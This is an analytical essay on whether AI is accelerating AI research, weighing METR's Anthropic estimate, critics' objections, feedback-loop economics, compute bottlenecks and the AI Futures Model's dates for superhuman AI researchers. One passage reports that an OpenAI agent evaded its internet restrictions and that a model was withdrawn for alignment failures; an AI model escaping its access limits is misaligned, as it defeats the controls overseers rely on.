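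Zvi quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of the index, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Extrapolating from two published points can give very different dates. If the share keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it reaches 100% in early 2028. If the odds (the ratio of the share to the remainder) keep growing at the same rate, the share passes 90% by about February 2027. Neither calculation allows for the possibility that the last tasks are much harder than the first.

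OpenAI's figures on real research tasks suggest slower progress towards full automation. Its agents succeeded on 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, and Naam estimates that they are reliable only on much shorter ones.

An agent that usually fails can still save some time. Suppose a task takes six hours by hand, and handing it to an agent costs half an hour for writing the instructions and checking the result. If the agent succeeds 35% of the time and its failures are worthless, the expected time is

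0.5 + 0.65 × 6 = 4.4 hours

The researcher therefore works about 1.4 times as fast. At 80% success, the expected time is 1.7 hours and the speed-up is 3.5 times. So the reliability that Naam emphasises could determine whether the speed-up is modest or very large. If Anthropic's agents have become more reliable than OpenAI's, or its researchers have become better at picking suitable tasks, the speed-ups at the two companies could be quite different.

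Google DeepMind published automation results in its safety report for Gemini 4. According to Tadepalli, they look closer to OpenAI's results than to METR's estimate for Anthropic. But OpenAI reports how often agents complete a task, while METR estimated the pace of a whole company. AI that mainly assists people could raise that pace without doing many tasks alone.

In an independent study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both of the agents' results. Two cases can't establish a success rate, but they fit the distinction between an automated coder and a superhuman AI researcher.

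### Tadepalli's objections

Tadepalli had already tried to check METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced. By 22 November he was less comfortable with that conclusion. He still accepts that Anthropic's progress has sped up, but thinks AI explains less of the speedup than METR says.

His most direct objection is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in the compute that researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli calculates from Greenblatt's model that experimental compute growing at twice its trend would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24, even with no change in what AI does for researchers. He thinks such growth is very likely, because a sensible company gives researchers more chips when each of them can run more experiments.

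Even if he is right about that growth, it leaves most of the acceleration unexplained. Dividing a twofold speed-up by 1.24 leaves a factor of about 1.6 for everything else. In the multiplicative terms used above, experimental compute would account for about 31% of the acceleration, and AI for at most 69% instead of 80%. The two could matter equally, as Tadepalli expects, only if compute had grown even faster or something else accounted for a good part of the rest.

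If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI also indirectly caused the part of the speed-up that came from those chips. Tadepalli's distinction still matters for the future because a company has to pay for additional chips and house them, so this source of acceleration is less likely to reinforce itself than better AI researchers would be. Anthropic could settle much of the disagreement by publishing how fast its experimental compute has grown.

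Tadepalli also argues that the uplift needed to explain METR's result is implausible. He had previously used a sevenfold uplift, well below the twelvefold uplift in the Slack polls. He now points out that if AI made every researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should be more willing to fire 98% of its researchers, or to lose 91% of its experimental compute, than to give up the best models. He doubts that its researchers would agree with either statement.

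The 98% figure depends on the assumption that adding researchers raises output much less than speeding them up does. Tadepalli's numbers fit a rule in which research output rises with the square root of headcount but in direct proportion to each person's speed. Making everyone seven times as fast would then raise output as much as having 49 times as many people, so a company could lose 48 of every 49 researchers after the speedup and still produce as much as before. A different rule would lower the figure, but not by enough to make it sound reasonable. If output rose with headcount to the power 0.8, the company could still lose 91% of its researchers.

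The best reply is that METR inferred the faster pace mainly from its index and the redacted evidence and gave the polls very little weight, so its conclusion doesn't depend on a sevenfold uplift. Tadepalli and Cotra used the polls afterwards to show that AI could account for all of the acceleration. If the true uplift is much lower, either something else contributed to the acceleration or the pace was slower than METR thinks.

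OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. According to Tadepalli, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use the best current models instead of GPT-5.2. Under the same square-root rule, if a team is cut to 60% of its size, each person must work √(1/0.6), or 1.29, times as fast for the team to keep up. The answer about compute also implies a speedup of about 1.3 times. Tadepalli finds that in Greenblatt's model, an uplift of that size speeds up overall progress by a factor of only 1.10 to 1.12, though he expects the true uplift to be somewhat higher.

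OpenAI's question improves on the Slack polls by making people think about what they would give up instead of just naming a multiple. But the figure of 1.3 compares current models with GPT-5.2, a capable model from December 2025, rather than with no AI. If GPT-5.2 already made researchers 1.5 times as fast as they would be without AI, the total uplift would be 1.5 × 1.3, or about 2. METR's baseline also ends in October 2025, before GPT-5.2 came out, so the survey leaves out part of the gain that METR is trying to explain. OpenAI's researchers may also judge their own productivity no better than Anthropic's do.

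Tadepalli's two estimates, a factor of 1.12 from AI's help to researchers and 1.24 from experimental compute, multiply to about 1.39, almost the same as the 1.4 Ord infers from the test scores. Both arguments could therefore be right, in which case Anthropic sped up by about 40% and AI contributed less to that than compute did. This speedup is within METR's range of 1.3 to 3 but below the index's confidence interval, which starts at 1.5. If this account is right, METR also misjudged the evidence that only it and Anthropic have seen.

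Tadepalli's last piece of evidence is Google DeepMind's recovery. Six months earlier, Google's best public model was far behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI, and many people assumed that the leaders' better internal models would keep them ahead. Google's Gemini Carbon and Gemini Neon have since done very well on benchmarks. He argues that if AI help were already the decisive factor in progress, a company with weaker internal models should have struggled to catch up.

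Google may have had other advantages, such as more compute, and it is usually easier to follow than to lead. Google's public models also show little about the gap between the companies' internal models, as Tadepalli accepts. His argument is weaker against METR's claim about Anthropic's pace than against the idea that one company's lead is already helping it pull further ahead of the others.

A speed-up well above 1.4 at Anthropic still seems more likely than not, because METR saw much more of the evidence than its critics did and had not expected to find a speed-up that large. The share of it due to AI is less certain. Several forecasters relied on both numbers when they moved their dates considerably after the report.

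### Well-specified tasks and everything else

METR's estimate applies to tasks whose answers are easy to check, like those in the index. METR doesn't know whether progress on broader, less well-defined work has sped up by as much. It also didn't examine Google or OpenAI, so a doubling at Anthropic may not apply to the whole industry.

The finding provides little evidence about how fast agents are getting better at office software or when they will be able to do most remote jobs. Tadepalli similarly argues that evidence of AI speeding up AI research does not show that automated research would lead to superintelligence.

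Anthropic's research accelerated while the best agents still failed more than half of the long workflows in OSWorld 2.0, so weakness at computer use evidently did not stop models from helping its researchers a lot. The remaining work, such as deciding which of ten ideas deserves a large experiment, may depend less on computer use than on the judgement that the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study lacked.

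## Theoretical arguments about bottlenecks

If AI speeds up only part of AI research, the rest of the work limits how fast the whole can go. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this point about processors in 1967, and engineers call the resulting formula Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, the whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can do 80 days' worth of the work 12 times as fast. Those 80 days shrink to 6.7, and the other 20 don't change. The project then takes 26.7 days, which is 3.75 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would leave the 20 days, so the project could never go more than 5 times as fast.

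The formula treats the length of the slow part as fixed. In this example, the slow part's share of the project's time grows from a fifth to three quarters, so the company has a strong reason to work on it next. If AI then halves the 20 days, the speed-up rises from 3.75 times to 6 times. The software company in the study by He and colleagues did something similar when it handed much of its code review to AI.

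*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this shift. Better technology lets AI do more research with each chip and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Two doublings of the technology level would raise the ceiling in the example from 5 to 20 if each doubling halved that share, but to less than 6 if each cut it by only 7%. The argument from Amdahl's law against rapid progress therefore depends on the last human tasks resisting automation for a long time.

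### The feedback loop

Amdahl's law covers a single speed-up. In recursive self-improvement, better software does more research, which leads to still better software. Economists describe this loop with an equation that Charles Jones introduced for research in general. Leaving out a constant, it is

growth rate of A = L^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of AI software. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) measure it by how little training compute a model needs to reach a given ability, so A doubles when the same ability takes half as much compute. Matching GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, took about 1/700 as much training compute in 2026 as in 2019, so A doubled roughly every nine months.

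L is the amount of research labour, and λ (lambda) sets how much extra labour helps. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make software improve twice as fast. But λ is probably lower, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. At λ = 0.5, doubling the researchers raises the pace by 41%. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0.5, each doubling of A slows further progress by 29% unless more researchers join.

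While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does it, better software means more or better researchers on the same chips. If L rises in proportion to A, the equation becomes

growth rate of A = A^(λ − β)

Growth then speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, each doubling takes 19% less time than the one before. If the two values are swapped, each doubling takes 23% longer than the one before.

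The two exponents are hard to measure separately, but their ratio is easier. When software improves at a steady rate, the extra research effort must be offsetting the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, so λ/β equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both roughly tripled each year before coding agents became common, which gives a ratio of 1, the border between progress speeding up and fading. The other estimates they collect for leading models range from 2.5-fold to tenfold software improvement a year, partly because some cover only the first stage of training. The ratio could therefore be between about 0.8 and 2.1.

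According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That would make β positive, but growth can still speed up if λ is larger than β. Nathan Lambert's objection in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* is about λ. He expects more waste and repetition as companies put more compute and agents on a problem, so he expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential.

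However, duplication is a bigger problem for researchers working in parallel than for a single researcher who works faster. Noahpinion quotes Dwarkesh Patel's estimate that an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much in a week as a human, because AI already works around ten times as fast and doesn't stop at night. A speedup of that size could be worth much more than employing 50 times as many researchers.

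When λ exceeds β, the equation reaches infinity at a finite date, which no real system can do. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord finds that such runaway growth is harder to achieve than the economists' models suggest, because the time for one trip around the loop must shrink rapidly towards zero. If training and testing a new model always took at least a month, there could be at most twelve trips a year, and progress could not reach infinity at a finite date. It could still be faster than exponential, with each trip bringing a larger gain than the last, so Ord's result doesn't rule out a very fast takeoff.

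### Whether researchers can replace experiments

Automated researchers would still need chips for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If the number of automated researchers rises a thousandfold while the number of chips stays the same, each researcher can run only a thousandth as many experiments.

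Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. Extra labour is useless without extra compute if this elasticity is near zero, but can largely replace compute if it is well above 1. Demirer and colleagues applied the same measure to AI output and human effort.

Whitfill and Wu got opposite results from two models. In their main model, labour and compute are strong substitutes, so automated researchers could keep speeding up progress on a fixed stock of chips. In their alternative model, which assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, the elasticity of substitution is about zero. A company with ten times as many chips then can't run any more experiments, because each one needs ten times as much compute. Whitfill and Wu had little data, and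 in their later paper with Cunningham and others, they call the findings inconclusive.

Better researchers might get more out of the same chips by choosing experiments well, stopping bad ones early and learning more from small ones. Small experiments are enough only if their results hold at full scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which new algorithms help only once there is enough training compute to use them, so AI stops improving soon after compute stops growing. There is some evidence for a milder version. By one estimate, algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. This may be partly because researchers expected more chips every year, so they had little reason to look for methods that would work without more chips.

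Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates AI research with a fixed amount of compute. It assumes that half of recent AI progress came from more compute and half from better software, so with compute fixed, software has to improve more than twice as fast as before for overall progress to accelerate.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without more staff, chips or other outside inputs. They estimate that this requires each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

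The threshold comes from the slope of the index, which rises about 0.065 points for each 1% improvement in software. For the loop to sustain itself when λ/β is 1, that rise must increase research effort by 1%, which works out to about 15% per point. The slope also fits Forethought's assumption, since a year in which software triples adds about 7 points, half of the index's recent yearly rise.

To estimate the actual strength, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no speed-up at the start and, based on reports from Anthropic's staff, a fourfold speed-up by 2026. This implies a speed-up of about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that the loop was not self-sustaining over this period.

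The answer is sensitive to how fast software has been improving. The table repeats their calculation with other estimates they cite, assuming in each case that research effort triples every year.

| Software improvement per year | λ/β | Research gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With tenfold improvement, a gain of 9% per point would be enough. But the threshold could also be higher, because research effort may be growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would make λ/β lower. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that internal coding agents' share of its research compute had grown a hundredfold in six months.

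The loop also seems to be getting stronger, since the 9% gain per ECI point is an average over a period when early models helped very little. At the threshold, research productivity would double about every 4.5 points, or about every four months at the recent pace. Reported uplift in Anthropic's informal polls doubled in a few months. The polls are weak evidence, but even if we discount them heavily, the most recent gain per point could be well above 9%.

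Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, it would need to be only about 1.7 times stronger. To compare these estimates with measured speed-ups, let q be the loop's strength as a fraction of the threshold. In the economists' model, once growth has settled, the loop multiplies the pace of software progress by

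1 / (1 − q)

Naam's estimate implies a q between 0.1 and 0.2, which makes progress 11% to 25% faster. Cunningham and colleagues' numbers imply a q just below 0.6, which more than doubles the pace. If we treat the estimates for Anthropic as settled rates, METR's AI-attributable factor of about 1.7 corresponds to a q of 0.4, and Tadepalli's 1.12 to about 0.1. This conversion is rough because Anthropic's pace has probably not settled and its overall progress also depends on training compute. Still, Naam's view fits Tadepalli's estimate fairly well and is hard to reconcile with METR's, so much of the disagreement about the loop is about how much AI already helps.

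A self-improvement loop can also more than double the pace of progress without being self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this point with a number like the reproduction number of a disease. The loop is self-sustaining when the number is above 1, meaning that each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size. The number can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible. The acceleration at Anthropic therefore doesn't prove that the loop is self-sustaining, and a steady trend on public benchmarks would not rule it out.

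Even a self-sustaining loop may not last. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to improve some parts of model training much more than others. If two necessary processes use equal amounts of compute and AI makes one of them a hundred times as efficient, total efficiency only doubles. Some processes also have a ceiling. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast. Progress might therefore come in spurts, separated by slowdowns that last until AI gets better at whichever part has become the slowest.

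### Limits in how models learn

Recent agents got much of their skill from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and training strengthens whatever led to success. Toby Ord has argued that this uses compute very inefficiently. A model may work for hours and then learn only whether it passed or failed, at most one bit of information, whereas ordinary text gives it something to learn from at every word.

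Longer tasks make the problem worse. If time horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold in a year, while the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold. If the compute needed for an attempt rises in proportion to its length, the number of full-length attempts that a fixed share of the chips can run falls by almost 60% a year. In a reply to Patel's 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Ryan Greenblatt said that companies would probably overcome inefficient learning with tricks such as building many practice environments and training a model once for use everywhere. Horizons had reached about a work-week by autumn 2026 without an obvious slowdown, so if the compute needed for reinforcement learning is a limit, its effect is not yet visible in the trend.

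Patel's main objection in 2025 was that models don't learn on the job. A human editor gets better over six months by noticing small mistakes and learning what the audience likes. A model can pick up some of this within a session, but it loses most of it when the session ends, and Patel doubted that written notes could make up for this loss. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that it would take about a decade to make agents work, partly because they could not learn on the job or use computers well.

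Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested to Patel in early 2026 that human-style learning might not matter much. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei places what a model learns within a session somewhere between human short-term and long-term memory (*On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, replying to Patel's essay, accepted that human-style learning matters but gave even odds of AI achieving it by the end of 2028, because once AI has sped up research, an innovation that seems years away could arrive within months.

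Greenblatt's comparison of computing power supports the view that a solution could quickly have large effects. He estimates that a human lifetime involves about 3 × 10²³ operations, and he expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon. If AI could learn as much from a given amount of computation as people do, one such run would be worth about 3,000 lifetimes of learning. Greenblatt infers that matching human learning must be difficult or expensive, and he expects companies to automate AI research before they achieve it.

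Patel has since moved his dates much earlier. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* quotes his prediction that AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Noahpinion quotes part of his reasoning. AI went from unreliable arithmetic to superhuman mathematics in about three years, and Patel now thinks AI research is similar, since researchers can check results and AI can practise thousands of times. This is a good argument for small improvements that a quick test can measure. It is less convincing for choosing which large experiment to run, because each one is expensive and there can't be thousands of them.

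Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, thinks that language models are the wrong approach to human-level intelligence. In his view, a system that learns mainly by predicting text doesn't form a good enough model of the world to plan in it. If he is right, how much this delays superintelligence depends on when language models reach their limit. If they can take over AI research before then, automated researchers can look for the better approach. If research requires the abilities they lack, the automation of AI research stalls before there is a superhuman AI researcher, and humans have to find that approach themselves.

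### Chips, money and deliberate pauses

Training compute for leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, faster than the total stock of AI chips is growing now. If both rates continued, the largest training run's share of the world's chips would grow by about a third each year, which can't go on for long. Patel argued in 2025 that limits on chips, electricity and money would all prevent this growth from continuing past 2030. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, expects a worldwide compute bottleneck in about 2028. His median forecast for AI that can do 90% of knowledge work is 2034, and in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* he lists the bottleneck among the reasons this might be too early.

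A bottleneck in 2028 might come too late to delay the early milestones much. On the faster trend, time horizons reach a work-year in mid-2028. If progress dropped to half speed at the start of that year, they would reach a work-year in early 2029, about half a year later. The delay would be much longer for milestones still several years away.

80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* argues that AI earnings would pay for more chips. If a chip that costs $2 an hour to run can do a knowledge worker's job, it might bring in $20 or even $200 an hour, and investors would put trillions of dollars into making more. AI workers could also help speed up chip production. But Cunningham and colleagues expect economic loops like this to be slower than the software loop. The chip loop also requires AI to do ordinary office jobs well enough for customers to pay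 for them, so unreliable computer use could slow the growth of compute even if it doesn't directly affect AI research.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth over three years.

AI companies have also slowed down deliberately. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had paused part of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks. In September it paused training that involved tools for its most capable models, after an agent evaded its internet restrictions. It also withdrew the planned GPT-6.1 Astra because of what Mowshowitz's *AI #188* calls alignment failures, meaning that the model did not reliably behave as its developers intended. By 19 November, however, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which matched Anthropic's latest Fable model on the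 ECI, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. The delay in public releases was therefore a month or two, less than half the time it takes the time horizon to double.

Governments could impose much longer delays. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports on a paper by Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and others that proposes limits on how fast AI capabilities may grow and the power to stop high-stakes experiments. Noahpinion, which is sceptical of such plans, estimates that halving the pace of progress might move an intelligence explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Such delays are as large as many of the disagreements between forecasters, so forecasts that assume no slowdown omit an important factor.

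### Whether the lag in computer use matters

AI's weakness at computer use probably won't delay a superhuman AI researcher much, because AI research requires little computer use. Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar argument in 2024 in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He argued that AI that can't yet make coffee could still do machine-learning research on a computer. Research also requires judgement, which is harder for AI. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview's decisions were better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. This gives some support to forecasts of early automation, although Anthropic ran the test itself, and models did badly when METR asked them to design evaluations.

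People disagree much more about what follows. Those who expect the later milestones to come quickly after that, like Mowshowitz, see weak computer use as just another research problem. Automated engineers could copy ordinary office programs, invent millions of tasks in them and train models on the results. Patel expects automated engineers to build tens of thousands of times more training environments than exist now. If they sped up progress in computer use fivefold, a 23-month lag would close in less than five months.

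In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that automating AI research will not quickly produce general superintelligence. He thinks AI gets good at what it can practise, and that companies have no data for practising most jobs. Code was an exception because the internet contains the work itself. For running a company or designing a military drone, it mostly contains descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. He argues that AI that learns more efficiently from data would not solve this problem, because the relevant data don't exist.

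Reed also doubts that automated researchers could create this data inside a data centre, because they would have no reliable way to tell whether they were succeeding. For example, on SWE-bench, a coding test, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. He also argues that some information doesn't exist until people act, since nobody knows whether customers will prefer a product until someone offers it to them. An isolated AI could therefore keep raising its test scores without getting much better at the work.

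Tadepalli considers the step from a superhuman AI researcher to top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) the main point of dispute. Cunningham and colleagues model this dispute mathematically by separating the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter elsewhere. In their model, only the narrow abilities contribute to further algorithmic progress, so algorithms could improve faster and faster while broad abilities lag behind. They think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

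Anyone who expects a short gap has to assume that practice in artificial environments carries over to real work, or that automated researchers will soon find a way for AI to learn from little experience. They also have to assume there will be enough compute for all this training. Amodei claims that skills already generalise beyond tasks with checkable answers, but Reed sees little public evidence of this. He cites Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, whose engineers may each spend a week fixing one observed weakness in a model. If training carried over widely, so much piecemeal work should be unnecessary.

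People who expect a long gap have to assume that the missing data can't be bought, simulated or collected quickly. Their strongest argument may be that feedback is slow. If a business decision takes six months to show its effects, ten rounds of trial and error take five years, however fast the AI thinks. But a company could test thousands of decisions at once and combine the lessons, which no human manager can do. As Reed argues, it would need to put AI into many real workplaces first, and that might take months or years depending on how willing customers were.

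The definition of TED-AI narrows the disagreement somewhat because it allows the system three months to prepare. An AI that couldn't do most jobs on the first day would still qualify if it could learn them from three months of real experience, but not if it needed several years of feedback from each profession.

Operating office software seems to be one of the easier cases. Developers can copy programs, reset them after a mistake and often check the final state automatically, and scores on short tasks rose quickly. Reed himself suggests computer use as a way for agents to act outside text and gain experience of other work. Automated researchers would probably fix most of the weakness in computer use within months. The OSWorld 2.0 failures that involve unstated facts, changing circumstances and knowing when to ask matter more for the date, because they resemble the parts of a job that are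 hard to simulate. If those failures persist, TED-AI could come years after a superhuman researcher.

The gap between software and computer use should start to show which side is right. By the rough estimate from OSWorld 2.0, it stayed at around 30- to 60-fold while both horizons grew. If faster AI research carries over to computer use, computer use should now start to catch up with software, including on programs and tasks that companies did not train for. If it doesn't, the gap should stay about the same or widen, with gains mostly where companies have paid for new training environments. Comparing automatic grades with human verdicts on the same work would also help. If Reed's argument is right, automatic grades will rise faster than human verdicts, whereas a short gap to TED-AI requires human verdicts to keep up.

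## Forecasting models that turn the evidence into dates

A forecasting model uses estimates like those in the previous sections, such as how fast time horizons double and how much AI helps researchers, to calculate when AI would reach each milestone. The forecast of superintelligence in 2034 came from the AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025. The project's forecasters have since moved their own dates earlier three times.

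### From computing power to a superhuman researcher

The model's central quantity is effective compute, which is the leading AI model's training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its software. If a company trains with four times as much compute as the year before, and its new algorithms need only a third as much for the same result, effective compute grows twelvefold. Each tenfold increase in effective compute adds a fixed number of points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the top score was 161 and rising by 15 points a year.

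As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of the coding at an AI company. The automated coder arrives when that share reaches 100%. The share follows an S-shaped curve that would level off above 100%. If it levelled off at exactly 100%, people would always do some coding tasks better than AI, which the forecasters consider unrealistic.

The model limits how much extra coding labour can speed up research, because experiments still need chips. In the December version, the 90% range for the speedup from unlimited coding labour was very wide, from 2 to 201 times. At the low end, an automated coder would at most double the pace of research.

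The model also tracks research taste. The authors estimate that taste lets the best human researchers get about four times as much out of their experiments as median ones. In the model, AI becomes a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) when it has automated coding and its taste matches that of the best human researchers. Better research makes the software more efficient, which raises effective compute and so improves both coding and taste. Since August, the model has also assumed that the company must train a new AI system before it benefits from new algorithms, which makes very fast takeoffs rarer.

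To forecast when top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive, the model adds further jumps in ability, each as large as the gap between a median researcher and a top one. It has no separate input for skill at office software or for the difficulty of getting training data from other professions, so a persistent weakness at handling expense claims would barely change its forecast date for TED-AI.

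### How much each input matters

Nobody knows how much effective compute an automated coder requires. The forecasters originally inferred it from METR's time horizons, which made the forecast date depend heavily on whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. In August they added two other methods, one based on a company's revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the company's software engineers. They trust the coding uplift method most.

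An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. The time until an automated coder is then

months = D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

where u is the uplift today, U is the uplift at which AI counts as an automated coder, and D is the doubling time of uplift minus 1. Daniel Kokotajlo's best guesses were an uplift of 2 in August, a doubling time of 5 months and a requirement of 20. That makes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. The table changes one of his inputs at a time.

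| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months instead of 5 | November 2027 |
| Uplift today of 4 instead of 2 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today of 1.2 instead of 2 | May 2029 |
| Requirement of 32 instead of 20 | September 2028 |

The value of 1.2 comes from METR's second trial with developers, which found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, and the value of 4 is the average that Anthropic's staff reported in an April survey. METR thinks its result is too low. Switching between the two values moves the date by about 20 months, more than any other change in the table, so better measurements of how much AI helps now would narrow the forecast considerably.

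The doubling time is also based on surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, these figures imply a doubling every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen this to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model covered by the last survey, was ahead of the company's long-term trend. They argue that if staff exaggerated by a constant amount, it would not distort the growth rate much, but growing enthusiasm would.

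The leading company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI, and the revenue method uses this trend. The forecasters guess how much a company would be earning when it first had an automated coder, then calculate when it would reach that revenue. Weak computer use could affect the model's dates only through this method, since customers will pay less for agents that can't handle their software. But the effect would be indirect, and the forecasters give revenue less weight than uplift.

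Once the automated coder arrives, the most important input is how quickly research taste improves as effective compute grows. On the model's scale, Kokotajlo sets this rate at 3, his co-author Brendan Halstead at 2.69 and Eli Lifland at 2.3. An outside check of the December version found that the date of superintelligence is very sensitive to this rate. Several other inputs could also make the period between an automated coder and superintelligence longer than six and a half years, including the number of jumps needed for TED-AI and how much a shortage of chips for experiments slows research.

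One wrong input can badly distort a forecast. According to Scott Alexander, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model came close on AI spending and the price of computing power, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the true rate was about 200%. Over five years, algorithms become 3.7 times as efficient at 30% a year and 243 times as efficient at 200%. Cotra had said that this was the input she was least sure of.

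### The 2034 date and the forecasters' own views

*AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, by the Japanese technology editor 一色, gives the dates the press generally reported, May 2031 for the automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. These dates came from a single model run with every input set to Lifland's median. The result of such a run can differ a lot from the median result of many runs.

Suppose a forecast has two stages, and each is equally likely to take 1, 3 or 8 years. Adding the two stages' medians gives 6 years, but the median total is 9 years, because five of the nine equally likely combinations take 9 years or more. A long delay in either stage makes the total long, even if the other stage is quick.

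Lifland also adjusts his model's results. In January 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, he put the automated coder about a year and a half later than the model's date, but TED-AI about a year and a half earlier. He thought the model's takeoff was too slow because it left out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy. His median for TED-AI was January 2035, and Kokotajlo's was December 2030. Neither matched the widely reported date of mid-2034, when the press said Lifland expected superintelligence.

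The table keeps model output apart from personal forecasts. The "superhuman coder" of 2025 is a slightly more demanding version of the automated coder.

| When | Whose forecast | Milestone | Date | Kind of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | Automated coding through to superintelligence | 2027 | Most likely year |
| April 2025 | Original model, two versions | Superhuman coder | 2027 and 2028 | Model medians |
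| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | 2028 | Personal median |
| April 2025 | Lifland | AGI | 2031 | Personal median |
| December 2025 | AI Futures Model | Automated coder | May 2031 | One run with median inputs |
| December 2025 | AI Futures Model | Superintelligence | July 2034 | One run with median inputs |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo | TED-AI | December 2030 | Personal median |
| January 2026 | Lifland | TED-AI | January 2035 | Personal median |
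| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Personal median |
| April 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder | Mid-2030 | Personal median |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | November 2027 | Personal median |
| August 2026 | Halstead | Automated coder | January 2029 | Personal median |
| August 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder | January 2030 | Personal median |
| November 2026 | All authors | SAR | Likely in 2027 | Personal forecasts |
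| November 2026 | All authors | TED-AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 | Personal probabilities |

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes the original scenario as roughly 80th percentile for speed, meaning that about four in five possible futures would be slower.

The later rows are also based on a slightly different question. Until August, the forecasters hadn't agreed whether to allow for governments or companies slowing AI down. Since then, they have forecast what would happen if AI progressed as fast as technically feasible. Any forecaster who had been allowing for a slowdown would have moved their dates earlier at that point without learning anything new about AI.

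### Why the dates moved later and then earlier

The December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than the original model did. The AI Futures Project attributed this in significant part to lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before fully automating coding. Suppose researchers would need another 60 months to build an automated coder without AI's help. If AI makes them 1.5 times as fast on average, they need 40 months. At 1.1 times, they need about 55. Switching from the higher estimate to the lower one therefore delays the forecast date by about 15 months, even if AI systems are as good as before.

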